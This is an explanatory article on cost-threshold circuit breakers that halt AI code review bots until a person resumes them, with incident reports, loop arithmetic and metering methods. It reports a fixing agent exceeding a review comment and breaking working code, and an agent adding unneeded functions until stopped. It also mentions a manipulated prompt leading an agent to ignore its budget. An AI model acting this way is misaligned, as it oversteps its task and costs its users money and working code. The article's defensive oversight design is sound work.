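# Spending limits that pause AI code review bots until a person resumes them

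## What a cost-threshold circuit breaker is and how review bots spend money

A cost-threshold circuit breaker is a control that automatically stops paid work when measured spending passes a set amount. Here, that work is AI code review, in which software reads and comments on each proposed change to a program. Each review adds to the bill. Once the breaker stops the reviews, they stay stopped until an authorised person restarts them. The name comes from the electrical circuit breaker, by way of an older software pattern that protects programs from failing services.

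### Pull requests, review bots and coding agents

Programmers who share a code base seldom edit the main version directly. A programmer works on a separate branch, saves changes as commits, and uploads ("pushes") them to a hosting service such as GitHub or GitLab. The programmer then opens a pull request (GitLab calls it a merge request), a proposed change that others can review before it is merged into the main version. A reviewer reads the diff, which lists the lines added and removed, and leaves comments. The author responds with more commits, and each push updates the pull request.

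Until recently, colleagues reviewed each other's code. According to Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, review finds problems before they ship and spreads knowledge of the code around the team. Review bots, which use an AI model to review pull requests automatically and post their findings, take over much of the problem-finding because colleagues reading line by line can't keep up with the volume of changes. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, the number of changes landing each day in the main shared repository rose from about 2,500 in May 2026 to more than 30,000 in September.

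Much of this volume comes from coding agents, which are AI systems that write, commit and push code over many steps with little or no human input. They also respond to reviews. Osmani (2026), in *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code*, describes a /ship command that opens a pull request, runs a review, and fixes the findings it classifies as valid. It then monitors the pull request for up to seven days and works on failed checks, merge conflicts and new comments. Anthropic's *Claude Ship* combines a reviewing agent, a fixing agent and an approving agent in one product.

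Software can now both review code and respond to reviews, and each step can trigger the other. A comment leads to a push, and the push leads to another review. This review-fix loop can be expensive. In *I Accidentally Spent 1.5 Million Yen on Claude*, gogotanaka blames one for the loss.

### One review, from push to comments

AI providers charge by the token, a unit of text that is often a short word or part of a longer one. Input tokens (what the model reads) and output tokens (what it writes) have different prices. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, built a review bot for its own engineers, and its *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) gives an unusually full account of how the bot uses tokens.

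A push to a merge request starts a job on the company's build-and-test system. Before any model runs, ordinary code removes the parts of the diff that aren't worth paying to review, such as lock files, third-party code and most generated files. It then sorts the change by size and sensitivity. A change of ten lines or fewer usually gets two agents, and one of up to 100 lines gets four. A larger change, or one of any size that touches security-sensitive files, gets a coordinator and up to seven specialist reviewers for subjects like security, performance and documentation.

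The spending starts with the coordinator. Its prompt contains the merge request description, existing comments, earlier findings, the locations of the changed files and any instructions from the team. It launches the specialists, which run in parallel in separate sessions. Each specialist reads the parts of the diff relevant to its task, opens other source files, searches the code base, and returns findings graded by severity. The coordinator then merges duplicates, removes speculative findings, checks uncertain ones against the source, and posts a single structured comment. Anthropic's *Code Review*, the documentation for its commercial bot, describes a similar process, with a step that tests candidate findings against the code's behaviour before the bot posts them on the relevant lines.

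Review bots use most of their tokens re-reading the conversation. In each round, the model requests a file or a search, the agent adds the result to the conversation, and the model runs again. *FlowPlan* (2026) explains that every model call receives the whole conversation so far. Suppose a reviewer starts with 10,000 tokens and each call adds 2,000 more. By the twentieth call, the conversation is 48,000 tokens long, but the model has processed 580,000 input tokens in total. Doubling the number of calls would more than triple that total.

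Providers reduce this cost by caching the processed beginning of a conversation and charging less to read it again. Caching lowers the price but not the token count. Cloudflare's bot processed about 120 billion tokens in a month, and the great majority were cache reads. The coordinator alone wrote about 1.1 billion tokens and read 20.7 billion from the cache. Cloudflare also keeps the background on each merge request in one shared file to avoid paying for it seven times, once in each prompt.

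The cost per job varies widely. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times each on 500 programming problems from real GitHub issues. Input tokens made up most of the cost, even with caching. The most expensive of four identical attempts typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases one run used 30 times as many tokens as another. Those agents were repairing code, which is a broader job than reviewing it, but a review session runs on the same cycle of calls, so there is little reason to expect its cost to be much more predictable.

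Reviewing code can also cost more than writing it. Salim and Khatoonabadi (2026), in *Tokenomics*, measured token use in 30 small projects in ChatDev, a framework in which AI agents play the roles of a software company's staff. The review stage took 59.4% of the tokens on average, and the initial coding took 8.6%. The review stage is a loop in which one agent criticises the code and another revises it, so the 59.4% includes fixes as well as reviews. Because the study used one framework, one model and toy-sized programs, the exact share won't carry over to a company's code base.

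### Trigger modes and the cost of a pull request

A review bot needs a rule for when to run. This is its trigger mode, and there are three common ones:

- **Once per pull request.** The bot reviews when the author opens the pull request, and later pushes start nothing.
- **On every push.** Each upload of new commits starts a fresh review.
- **Only on request.** Nothing runs until someone asks, usually by typing a command in a comment.

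Anthropic offers all three, set separately for each repository, and a comment can also switch a single pull request over to reviews on every push. The arithmetic is simple:

cost of a pull request = number of reviews × average cost per review

Cloudflare's merge requests averaged 2.7 reviews each, counting the first review and the repeats as engineers pushed fixes. At an average of $1.19 per review, that is about $3.25 per merge request. Anthropic says its own, deeper reviews average $15 to $25 each, so 2.7 of them would cost roughly $40 to $68. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) describes a pull request that went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight. At Anthropic's average price, fifty reviews would cost $750 to $1,250.

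The size of the change and the bot's time limits hold down the cost of a single review. Cloudflare's bot, for example, aborts most specialists after five minutes and the whole group after 25. In every-push mode, nothing comparable limits the number of reviews. A person eventually gives up after repeated fixes, but a coding agent can keep pushing. Limiting the size or length of each review therefore does very little against a loop, because every review in the loop can be normal.

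Reviewing each pull request only once stops the cost from multiplying with every push, and for some teams that is enough. But fixes pushed after the review go unchecked, and a fix can introduce a new bug. Teams pay for a review on every push to have those fixes checked.

### The ordinary software circuit breaker

When a network service is down, a program that keeps calling it ties up its own resources while it waits and adds load to a service that may already be overloaded. *Circuit Breaker* (2014), an article on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, credits Michael Nygard's book *Release It* with popularising the circuit breaker, a small piece of code that wraps the risky call and counts failures. When the count reaches a threshold, the breaker trips, and from then on it returns an error immediately without making the call.

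Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker pattern* sets out the three states of the usual version:

- **Closed.** Calls go through, and the breaker counts recent failures. Too many within a given period, and it opens.
- **Open.** Every call fails at once. A timer runs.
- **Half-open.** When the timer expires, the breaker lets a limited number of calls through as a test. If they succeed it closes again, and if one fails it goes back to open and restarts the timer.

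The terms follow electrical usage, in which a closed circuit carries current and an *open* breaker stops it. Confusingly, engineers also say a control "fails open" when it breaks down and lets everything through.

Cloudflare put a breaker of this kind inside its review bot to deal with AI providers that are overloaded or down. It tracks the health of each tier of models separately. When the breaker for one model opens, the bot looks for a healthy substitute, normally the previous generation of the same model family. After two minutes, it sends a single test request to see whether the provider has recovered, because seven reviewers per merge request all retrying together could overload a recovering service again. The bot changes models only for errors that another model might avoid, such as "too many requests" or "service unavailable", and not for errors like a wrong password.

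### What changes when the breaker counts money

Cloudflare's provider breaker would not stop a review-fix loop, because nothing in the loop fails. The provider answers, the bot posts its findings, the agent pushes a fix, and the charge goes through. VirtualAgentics' *Circuit Breaker Pattern*, the manual for the breaker in a tool that processes review-bot comments, suggests tripping after three failures in a row instead of five and waiting 120 seconds instead of 60 for "cost optimization". Those settings save money on calls to a failing provider, but a loop of successful reviews keeps the failure count at zero and never trips the breaker.

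A cost-threshold circuit breaker adds up the cost of successful calls and trips when the total passes the threshold.

A spending breaker also has to restart differently. If it used the usual half-open state, it might trip at $200 and then, two minutes later, let one review through as a test. That review would succeed, as all the earlier ones did, so the breaker would close and the loop would continue.

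The self-resetting design depends on something else removing the cause of the problem while the breaker waits, which is what happens in outages. Microsoft notes that recovery comes from outside the breaker, for instance when somebody restarts a failed component or repairs a connection. Overload often clears without any repair. Slack's *Slowing Down to Speed Up* describes breakers in the company's build-and-test system that postpone test jobs when a service is overloaded and release them when it recovers. Slack also had a feedback loop, in which engineers tired of waiting requested the same tests again and made the queue longer. Waiting fixed this too, because the problem was load, which clears with time. The company reports two years without a cascading failure in its internal tools, where such failures had been common, though it was also reworking its test pipeline in that period, so the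 breakers may not be the only reason.

A review-fix loop doesn't stop on its own, because waiting doesn't change its causes. For example, the trigger mode may be set to every push, the agent may have instructions to address every comment, or the agent may be unable to satisfy a finding. Someone has to change a setting, close the pull request, or look at the work and decide that it is worth more money. A tripped breaker therefore stays tripped until an authorised person restarts the work, a rule called the human resume.

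Manual resets have precedent in software circuit breakers. The simplest breaker in the 2014 article has no timer and needs someone to reset it, like the one in a building. The half-open state is an added convenience. Microsoft still recommends a manual reset where recovery times are extremely variable, and it also suits a bot stuck in a loop, which won't recover until someone intervenes.

Requiring a person to resume the bot can delay reviews of legitimate changes, because a total in dollars can't distinguish a loop from a busy day with several large changes. If the breaker trips on legitimate work at midnight, that work goes unreviewed until someone looks, whereas an ordinary breaker would have let reviews resume within minutes. In exchange, the team limits its losses from a real loop, which would otherwise keep spending money until someone noticed.

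### Neighbouring controls

Several other controls get mixed up with this one, partly because vendors use words like "limit" for most of them.

| Control | What sets it off | Effect on reviews | What starts them again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending alert | Spending passes a set amount | None; someone gets a message | They never stopped |
| Rate limit | Too many requests in a short time | Refuses or delays the excess | The clock, usually soon |
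| Spending cap that resets by date | Spending passes the amount for the day, week or month | Refuses further paid reviews | The calendar, or an administrator who raises the cap |
| Manual off switch | A person decides to stop | Stops them | A person |
| Cost-threshold circuit breaker with human resume | Spending passes a set amount | Stops them | An authorised person |

An alert works only if somebody reads it in time. Anthropic, for example, posts Slack messages for another of its products at 75% and 90% of a monthly limit. A manual switch like Osmani's "/ship stop" also depends on a person, who has to notice the loop before stopping it.

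Rate limits don't catch review loops because the loops are slow. Anthropic's reviews take 20 minutes on average, so a loop on one pull request runs at most about three reviews an hour, too few to trigger a rate limit designed to protect a server. Over a full day, that pace allows up to 72 reviews, which would cost $1,080 to $1,800.

A cap that resets by date is the closest alternative to a circuit breaker and is easily mistaken for one because it also stops the spending, but it lets reviews restart on schedule whether or not anything has changed. Anthropic's *Code Review* documentation describes capped reviews resuming automatically at the next billing period, and Anthropic's gateway for companies has daily caps that reset at midnight UTC. With a daily cap of $200, a loop that starts on Friday evening could spend $600 by Sunday night.

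Once the reviews stop, the coding agent has no new comments to answer, so a simple loop may stay idle even after the reset. It restarts only if something else causes a push. An agent that also repairs merge conflicts and failing tests, as /ship does for up to seven days, has many other reasons to push.

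## How review loops spend money without supervision

A review-fix loop needs only a review bot that runs on every push and a coding agent with permission to answer its comments. In May 2026, a company called aisaac was using both during a large change, and the loop cost it about 1.5 million yen (roughly $10,000) in about a day. gogotanaka, a developer there, described the incident and gave these figures in a Japanese post, which was reposted in English translation.

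### The 1.5 million yen incident

The team had split the change into several stacked pull requests, each building on the one before. They did this partly because one very large pull request is hard to review and partly because of the release order. Anthropic's Code Review was running on the repository, set to trigger on every push.

Comments piled up, so the team handed them to AI agents running on its own computers. The agents had instructions to go through the unresolved comments, decide which ones deserved a fix, write the fix, run the local tests, push, reply, and then watch for new reviews for a while. gogotanaka meant to check the finished work at the end. The cycle went like this:

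1. The review bot reads a pull request and posts comments.
2. An agent picks the comments that need a fix, changes the code and pushes.
3. The push triggers a new review of that pull request.
4. The later pull requests in the stack still contain the old code. A rebase, which replays their commits on top of the new version, brings them up to date, and each one gets a push of its own.
5. Each of those pushes triggers a review too, and the new comments go back to step 2.

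The wait restarts after every push, so watching "for a while" sets no overall limit. If the wait is longer than a review, new comments can arrive before it ends.

The agents kept going after the team had finished work for the day. The team had little sense that it was spending money, because the agents on its own machines ran on a flat subscription. But the reviews ran on GitHub's side and used credits that Anthropic bills separately from its plans. Anthropic's console showed an average cost of $25.81 per review for the repository, but gogotanaka admits to underestimating what that meant. The warning came on a Saturday evening, from a channel that lists the company's card transactions. By then the organisation's total for the month had passed $10,000, almost all of it from about one day.

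gogotanaka gives four diagnoses:

- The team took the every-push setting too lightly for a review this expensive.
- It misjudged how stacked pull requests would interact with automatic reviews.
- It let the agents judge the comments, write the fixes and push them, with no person confirming any of it.
- It used the organisation's spending limit as the last line of defence, and $10,000 was far too high for that.

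Reviewing each pull request only once would have been enough to stop the loop. Requiring a person to approve each fix would have slowed the loop to the pace of those approvals. Avoiding stacked pull requests would have reduced the bill without ending the loop. A lower spending limit wouldn't have removed the causes of the loop either, but it would have limited the cost even though nobody had foreseen this combination of settings.

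Spending $10,000 in a day works out to over $400 an hour, so if an alert had arrived at midnight and nobody had read it until eight, the loop would have spent more than $3,000 in the meantime.

### How stacked pull requests multiply reviews

At $25.81 each, $10,000 pays for about 387 reviews. A loop on one pull request gets through 72 a day at most, at 20 minutes each. So on average more than five reviews must have been running at once. (The $10,000 is the organisation's total for the month and may include other spending, so the true count was probably somewhat lower.)

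The stack explains how so many could run together. Number the pull requests from 1 to N, starting with the one that all the others build on. A fix to pull request k changes the code underneath every later one, so pull request k and everything after it get a push and a review:

reviews caused by one fix to pull request k = N − k + 1

A fix to the first pull request therefore causes N reviews, and a fix to the last causes one. If every pull request gets one separate fix, the total is

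N + (N − 1) + … + 1 = N(N + 1)/2

gogotanaka doesn't give the size of the stack. The table uses three illustrative sizes at $25.81 a review. Its last column shows the cost if the agent collects the fixes for the whole stack first and then pushes each pull request once.

| Pull requests in the stack | Reviews, one separate fix to each | Cost | Cost if all fixes go out together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | $258 | $103 |
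| 8 | 36 | $929 | $206 |
| 16 | 136 | $3,510 | $413 |

With a stack of eight, separate fixes reach $10,000 after about 11 rounds, far fewer than the fifty-odd overnight rounds in InfoQ's example.

The formula also understates the problem because it assumes a fixed number of fixes. At aisaac, every extra review could produce comments, and so more fixes. If each review leads to a fix with probability p, and each fix is pushed separately, a standalone pull request needs an average of a = 1/(1 − p) reviews, including the first.

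In a stack, a review of one pull request can also set off reviews of all the later ones. Let S be the expected total for the later pull requests, counting from one initial review of each. Adding one more pull request underneath them raises the total to a(S + 1). Starting from an empty stack and applying this N times gives

expected reviews for the whole stack = a + a² + … + aᴺ

If half of all reviews lead to a fix, a is 2. Eight separate pull requests would then need an expected 16 reviews, for about $413. If the same eight are stacked, the expected number is 510, for about $13,200. If only a third of reviews lead to a fix, the stack needs about 74 reviews, for about $1,900. So a bot and an agent that settle quickly on ordinary pull requests can run for a very long time on a stack, even if neither has changed.

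A probability of one half is plausible for a first review. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the bot leaves substantive comments on 54% of the company's own pull requests, including 84% of those that change more than 1,000 lines and 31% of those that change fewer than 50. Repeat reviews should find less, and an agent that answers several comments in one push will spend less than the model predicts. Still, under the model, spending can grow out of control even if p stays only moderately high.

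### Why the loop need not settle

Review and repair can continue for many rounds because a review may miss problems that a later one reports, and a fix may add new ones. Most of the evidence comes from developers who wrote about a loop because it had annoyed them. Their anecdotes help explain how a loop keeps going, but can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

Review bots don't find every problem at once. In *Bugbot doesn't catch all issues on first pass*, a thread on the forum of the code editor Cursor, users of its review bot describe fixing one batch of comments only to get another about code that had been there from the start. One team got two new suggestions after merging the shared development branch into its own and changing nothing else. At least one concerned a function that was already present when the pull request opened. Another user began with a very positive view of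 the bot but found it tedious after 45 minutes and three rounds. Cursor's staff called the behavior a known issue.

The number of new findings may shrink with each review. Victoria (2026), in *The Never‑Ending AI Code Review*, got 12 issues from the first review, 8 from the second and 5 from the third. If each review kept finding about two thirds as many issues as the last, the seventh would find about one. That loop would eventually end, but at aisaac's prices the seven reviews would cost about $181 for one pull request, and a single remaining issue is still enough to trigger a fix, a push and another review. A commenter on the post attributed the problem to AI reviewers having no signal that the work is done.

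Each fix also adds new code for the next review to check. *POSTMORTUM*, a developer's account of work on an open-source project called Milhouse, describes thirty rounds of review over two weeks. The coding agent was building a component that had to compact expiring records without losing any in a crash. The first review found a real timing bug, and the later ones found real bugs too, but every fix added new lines to the same difficult code.

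The loop ended when somebody asked whether anything in the product used this component. Nothing did, and the team removed it from the release requirements. Every comment was right, so a person judging them one at a time would probably have approved every round. The loop cost about $200 in tokens, or less than $7 a round. Thirty reviews at aisaac's average would have cost about $774, so total spending is hard to estimate from the number of rounds alone.

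Imbue's *How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026) measured how much extra code a fixing agent can add. One agent wrote patches for programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark built on real software projects. A second agent reviewed the patches, and a third dealt with the comments. In one experiment, the reviewer raised issues on 8 of 15 patches that already passed every test. Six of the comments asked for more tests, and the other two concerned real problems or possible edge cases. In one case, the fixing agent went beyond the comment and broke working code.

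Imbue then compared two fixing models over 64 trials. The weaker one, Claude Sonnet, changed 46 lines on average when it had the full text of the review, and 343 in the worst case. With only a summary of each finding, its average fell to 19. The stronger Claude Opus changed about ten lines either way. Telling the fixing agent to act only when confident reduced Sonnet's excess changes and removed the worst failures, and it takes very little effort to try. The experiment shows that a patch that passes all its tests can easily set off another round, though Imbue ran only one round of review and repair per task and so didn't test what a second review would have found in the extra lines.

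*Agent is battling until eternity with the 'code reviewer'* reports a similar case on Replit, a service for building apps with AI. The agent kept adding unnecessary functions to a simple app in response to its built-in reviewer until the user stopped it.

Some loops repeat the same objections because the instructions contradict each other. In *I Let Agents Write My Code*, Bondarchuk describes writing a specification whose sections on behaviour and architecture disagreed about where a piece of logic belonged. The coding agent followed one section, and the reviewer objected, citing the other. When the agent switched, the reviewer raised the opposite objection. This went on for four rounds before Bondarchuk realised why.

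To address this, Bondarchuk added another model call after each review, which reads the loop's history and checks whether it is making progress. That call identified the two conflicting sections, which took two minutes to correct. The same pipeline also ran two or three extra cycles on some tasks over variable names and blank lines, because it was instructed to send back any pull request with comments. Changing the instructions to send back only pull requests with serious problems immediately reduced the number of cycles.

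In other cases the reviewer keeps rejecting the code for the same reason. Contrast Security's *When AI Reviewers Cannot Agree* describes a controlled run by one of the company's engineers. An agent had built a secure procedure for changing a user's email address but left in place an older function that could change the address without it. The reviewing agents spotted this in the first round and all agreed it was a serious flaw, but one wanted the old function to reject requests to change the address, another wanted it to strip out the email field, and a third wanted it to ignore the field.

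The coding agent chose rejection, which broke other parts of the application that sent back the whole user record. After it repaired that damage, four reviewers flagged the original flaw again. The run hit its limit after three rounds and about half an hour. It had started with one finding serious enough to block release and ended with 37 open findings, 7 of them blocking. This run was picked because it failed, and most runs in the company's wider set of tests converged.

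A reviewing agent may also repeat itself because it can't see the code that would settle its question. *Observations From Building a PR Review Loop* describes a reviewing agent that, for security, received only the diff and the description, so it couldn't open other files to check a possible problem. On large pull requests, it kept requesting changes and the coding agent kept trying to satisfy it, until the loop reached a preset number of rounds and the developer had to step in. It helped to tell the coding agent that the reviewer had seen only the diff, and to let the coding agent dismiss comments after checking them and explaining what it had found.

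Dismissing a comment helps only if the bot doesn't repeat it, though. GitHub warns in its documentation that Copilot, its AI assistant, may repeat comments when it reviews code again, even if someone has resolved or downvoted them.

Finally, a loop can run without any criticism of the code. *Claude Code Keeps Replying to Its Own PR Comments?*, by Mercer (a pen name used by the software company Aident), covers an August 2026 bug report about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The agent was watching a pull request for feedback. After it answered a genuine comment, its monitor picked up the answer as new feedback, and the agent replied to itself. The person who reported the bug saw this four times in one session. Checking who wrote the comment wouldn't have helped, because the agent posts through the user's own GitHub account.

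### Two studies of agents that overrun

In *Token Budgets*, independent researcher Khan (2026) looked for budget overruns by searching the public issue trackers of 21 open-source agent projects for words such as "runaway", "cost" and "infinite loop". Khan catalogued 110 of the 167 candidates. The catalogue includes 63 confirmed incidents that users reported. The other 47 entries are mostly cases where a maintainer acknowledged that a project lacked a working budget control, or where a user asked for one.

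Khan sorted all 110 entries into eight groups by cause. Retry loops are the largest group, with 27 entries, followed by problems with seeing or counting costs, with 22. The groups include 47 entries that aren't confirmed incidents, so 27 out of 63 is not the share of confirmed incidents caused by retry loops.

The grouping is fairly uncertain. When a second person sorted the same entries independently, the two sorters agreed with a Cohen's kappa of 0.44, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Their agreement was much higher, at 0.84, on the simpler question of whether an entry was a bug report, a feature request or a maintainer's comment. There is therefore good reason to believe the catalogue contains many real reports, but the finding that retry loops are the largest group is less certain.

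Khan chose the catalogue's projects and issues partly because they mentioned cost trouble, and says this rules out any estimate of how common overruns are. As a check, Khan took 20 popular agent projects without filtering for budget words and found candidate cases in 12 of them. One person did all the coding for that sample, and it also shows only that the problem recurs.

The largest single loss in the catalogue is about $2,150, roughly a fifth of aisaac's. The catalogue may miss larger losses because Khan's sources are public issue trackers, which don't cover closed commercial platforms. A company that loses $10,000 to a commercial review bot may complain only to the vendor. Khan also found no case where someone prevented an overrun before any user had paid for it, partly because people seldom file bug reports about money they didn't lose.

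*When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines source code instead of complaints. It defines an infinite agentic loop as a path in a program that can keep triggering model calls, tools or other agents with no effective limit. The paper's tool, IAL-Scan, looks for these loops without running the program. It translates the code into a common description of its model calls, retries, stored messages and limits, and connects these into a graph. It then searches the graph for cycles that lead to something costly or keep adding to the stored conversation, and checks whether any limit covers the whole cycle.

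The search covered 6,549 Python repositories that use one of eight agent frameworks, and it produced 340 candidates. A language model filtered these to 74 reports, and two of the researchers read each one. They confirmed 68 unbounded loops in 47 projects. The most common kind, with 17 cases, was a retry without a limit. In one project, a planning step keeps calling the model until the answer parses.

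Hou and colleagues found this fault in 47 of 6,549 agent projects, or about 0.7%, but the true rate may be higher because their tool misses some loops. They found seven that it had overlooked by going through alerts from two other detection methods, and they had no way to count the loops that all three methods missed. However, the figure may overstate how many projects waste money, because the researchers confirmed the loops by reading code. A loop with no limit may finish after two turns every time it runs and never cost much.

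The method's requirement that a limit cover the whole cycle applies directly to review bots. Capping an inner agent's turns doesn't stop an outer loop from restarting that agent. For example, if a team limits its coding agent to 50 turns per session but each new review comment opens a new session, each comment gives the agent another 50 turns.

### Loops that run between two products

The scan by Hou and colleagues would have missed the loop at aisaac. It covers only loops visible in source code and leaves out what the researchers call "purely semantic no-progress behavior", where the program runs normally but the work gets no closer to completion.

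The review bot reviews each push, posts comments and stops. The coding agent receives the comments, pushes a fix and stops. Neither program contains the loop, which runs through GitHub and exists only because someone picked a trigger mode in one product and wrote an instruction for the other. An analysis of either program could therefore correctly find nothing wrong with it. Each vendor also sees only its own half, so to Anthropic, a loop like aisaac's looks much like a customer pushing a lot of code.

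A vendor can still break the cycle itself. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent* (2025) announced that the agent would respond to a pull request comment only when someone with write access to the repository mentions it by name. The agent therefore doesn't act on a review bot's comments until a person passes them on. This works only if a person is controlling the account that mentions it. Claude Code posts under its user's name, so an agent set up that way could presumably mention Copilot and pass the check. Cursor instead limits automatic fixes pushed to the same branch to three per pull request in 24 hours, as its staff explain in *BugBot AutoFix stopping mid pr*.

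More kinds of work can now go through without anyone present. In August 2026 GitHub (2026) extended Copilot's automatic reviews to pull requests that bots open. Previously, there was no licensed account to charge for these reviews. Now an organisation that turns on the relevant policy pays for them directly. If it also has Copilot review every new push, a coding agent from another company can open a pull request, answer the comments and push fixes, and the organisation pays for each new review.

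## Measuring spending while reviews are running

At aisaac, the first spending figure that anyone acted on came from the company's card transactions, after most of the money had been spent. A circuit breaker needs a figure much sooner. Several are available, but the fast ones are mostly estimates, and exact figures arrive hours or days later.

### Where a spending figure comes from

The earliest data for measuring spending comes with the model's response. When a call finishes, the provider returns the answer and a usage record, which gives the number of tokens the model read and wrote. A team that runs its own review bot can calculate the cost of those tokens after every call and keep a running total.

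A gateway is a server between a company's software and its AI providers, so it can track spending for many programs at once by counting every call that passes through it. Amazon Web Services' *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs* recommends enforcing budgets at this kind of boundary, because a manipulated prompt could lead an agent to ignore a limit inside its own control loop. A gateway misses calls that bypass it, such as those from a developer's personal account.

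Providers also publish usage reports. According to Anthropic's *Usage and Cost API*, data typically appears within five minutes of a request finishing. The report breaks down token counts by the minute but dollar costs only by the day, so a breaker that needs dollar costs within minutes has to calculate them from the token counts.

Cloud companies' budget tools vary widely in speed. Google's *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* gives a delay of about ten minutes for its spending caps, and customers pay for whatever they use in that time. The caps can act this quickly because they use estimates. Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* explains that these estimates use list prices and ignore discounts, while actual costs can take more than a day to appear. A customer with a large discount will hit the cap before their actual spending reaches it. AWS's budget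 tool updates at most three times a day, usually 8 to 12 hours apart.

| Source | Typical delay | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Usage record in each response | None once the call ends | Exact token counts, but the team supplies the prices |
| Gateway counter | None once the call ends | The same, for calls that pass through it |
| Anthropic's usage report | About 5 minutes | The provider's token counts |
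| Google's cap on the Gemini API | About 10 minutes | An estimate at list prices |
| AWS Budgets | 8 to 12 hours between updates | Billing data |
| The provider's bill | A day to a month | What the customer owes |

Customers of a hosted bot such as Anthropic's Code Review can't use response records or a gateway, because the vendor makes the model calls. They can still estimate spending by counting reviews as they start and multiplying by the average cost. Costs vary widely between reviews, but much of the variation cancels out over a large number. If the standard deviation of a review's cost equals its mean, the total for 100 independent reviews will typically be off by about 10%. The estimate also depends on having the right average, and one taken from a month of small bug fixes won't reliably predict the cost of reviewing a large redesign.

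### From tokens to dollars

Providers charge different prices for new input, input they write to the cache, input they read back from it, and output:

cost of a call = new input × its price + cache writes × their price + cache reads × their price + output × its price

Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million tokens of new input, $5 for cache writes that last five minutes, $0.20 for cache reads and $20 for output. The reviewer in the earlier example makes 20 calls and processes 580,000 input tokens. If each call finds the earlier conversation in the cache, the reviewer writes only 48,000 of those tokens to the cache and reads the other 532,000 from it. Suppose it also produces 10,000 tokens of output.

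| Tokens | Number | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cache writes | 48,000 | $5.00 | $0.24 |
| Cache reads | 532,000 | $0.20 | $0.11 |
| Output | 10,000 | $20.00 | $0.20 |
| Total | 590,000 | | $0.55 |

A counter that applied the full input price to everything would put this review at $2.52, more than four times the real cost. Anthropic's usage records list cached tokens in separate fields, so a counter that reads only the ordinary input and output fields would show $0.20, a little over a third of the real cost.

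Raw token totals are a poor measure of spending. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) cites an experiment that removed 38.4% of the tokens that tools returned to an agent. The bill rose 6.8% because the agent spent extra turns working out what was missing and reading it again.

Price lists also go out of date. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives prices of $8 for input and $40 for output, down from $10 and $50 for the previous version, so a counter with the old prices would overstate those costs by 25%. A counter with one fixed price per model would also miss surcharges on the long sessions that cost the most. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, input and cache prices double for prompts longer than 272,000 tokens.

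### Hidden reasoning and missing counts

Many models produce reasoning before they answer, and providers charge for it as output even if the customer never sees it. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) gives an example of a call with 2,624 reasoning tokens and an answer of a few hundred.

Hidden reasoning causes little trouble for a counter that runs after the call, because, as Anthropic's *Steering thinking* explains, the output total in each usage record already includes it. But it makes costs hard to estimate in advance. Khan puts hidden reasoning at 5 to 50 times the visible output, and found that advance estimates for workloads with extended reasoning came to 12 to 40 times the actual cost.

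Khan's guarantee that spending stays under a cap excludes reasoning models, on the grounds that the output limit in a request may not cover hidden tokens. However, Anthropic describes the limit for current Claude models as a hard cap on reasoning and visible text combined, so the maximum output cost of a call can be known in advance. That maximum can be far above the usual cost. With a limit of 16,000 tokens on Opus 5.5, the output of one call could cost $0.32, while 500 tokens of output cost $0.01. The limit also applies only to a single request, and a review makes many requests.

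Customers can't check the hidden count themselves. *Token Inflation* (2026) points out that the evidence for an audit often comes from the provider whose billing is in question. That is a problem for whoever pays the bill, but if the provider inflates both the usage record and the bill, the breaker still trips at the amount the customer will owe.

Undercounts are more dangerous, because the breaker then trips late or not at all. Khan cites four bug reports about missing or wrong usage data in Pydantic AI, a framework for building agents, and simulated the effect using costs from real calls. When reported usage was half the true figure, 666 of 1,000 sessions went over their cap. When it was a fifth, every session did, by 138% on average. Correcting the counter against the real bill every three calls reduced the average overrun to about 23%.

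A breaker that cancels running reviews can also undercount their cost. When a model sends its answer piece by piece, the usage record comes at the end, so a program that cancels partway through may never receive it. The breaker should correct its total from the provider's report before anyone decides whether to resume.

### How far spending can pass the threshold

Suppose a breaker has a threshold of T dollars. At some moment spending passes T, but the breaker's figure is d hours behind, so reviews continue for another d hours. If they cost at most r dollars an hour, the delay adds up to r × d. Some reviews are still running when the breaker trips, and if it lets them finish, they add their remaining cost, R:

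final spending ≤ T + r × d + R

The delay d is the total time from the charge to the stop, including the wait between checks. Anthropic supports checking its report once a minute, so a five-minute reporting delay can grow to six minutes.

At aisaac's rate of $10,000 a day, r is about $417 an hour. The table shows the case where the threshold is $200 and eight reviews costing $25.81 each are still running, with none of their cost counted yet.

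| Delay | Added by the delay | Added by running reviews | Final spending, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | $5,000 | $206 | $5,406 |
| 8 hours | $3,333 | $206 | $3,740 |
| 10 minutes | $69 | $206 | $476 |
| 5 minutes | $35 | $206 | $441 |

With an eight-hour delay, the threshold hardly matters, because even a threshold of zero couldn't guarantee that this loop would stay under $3,500. With a five-minute delay, most of the overshoot comes from the reviews already running, and a meter with no delay would save only another $35.

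The formula has to use the highest rate during the delay, because a daily average can hide a much higher peak, which stacked pull requests make likely. If eight reviews are always running at once and each takes 20 minutes, the bot completes 24 reviews an hour, which cost about $619. At that rate, an eight-hour delay adds $4,956 instead of $3,333.

### Counting afterwards or reserving first

The simplest counter adds the cost of each call when it ends and refuses new calls once the total reaches the limit. VirtualAgentics' *Cost Estimation Guide* describes one in its tool for processing review-bot comments. The sample error message shows $5.23 spent from a budget of $5.00, which can happen because a call that starts while the total is below the limit can push it over.

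The overshoot depends on how much work happens between checks. If the breaker checks before every model call, the overshoot may be a few cents for each call in progress. If it checks only between sessions, the overshoot can be many times the limit. *Can Your Agent Outspend Its Limit?* (Bartak, 2026) reports tests at the software company Orbyt Labs in which a one-cent ceiling stopped the work only after estimated usage had reached about 48 cents in one case and 40 cents in another. The company's test protocol had wrongly described this control as a reservation.

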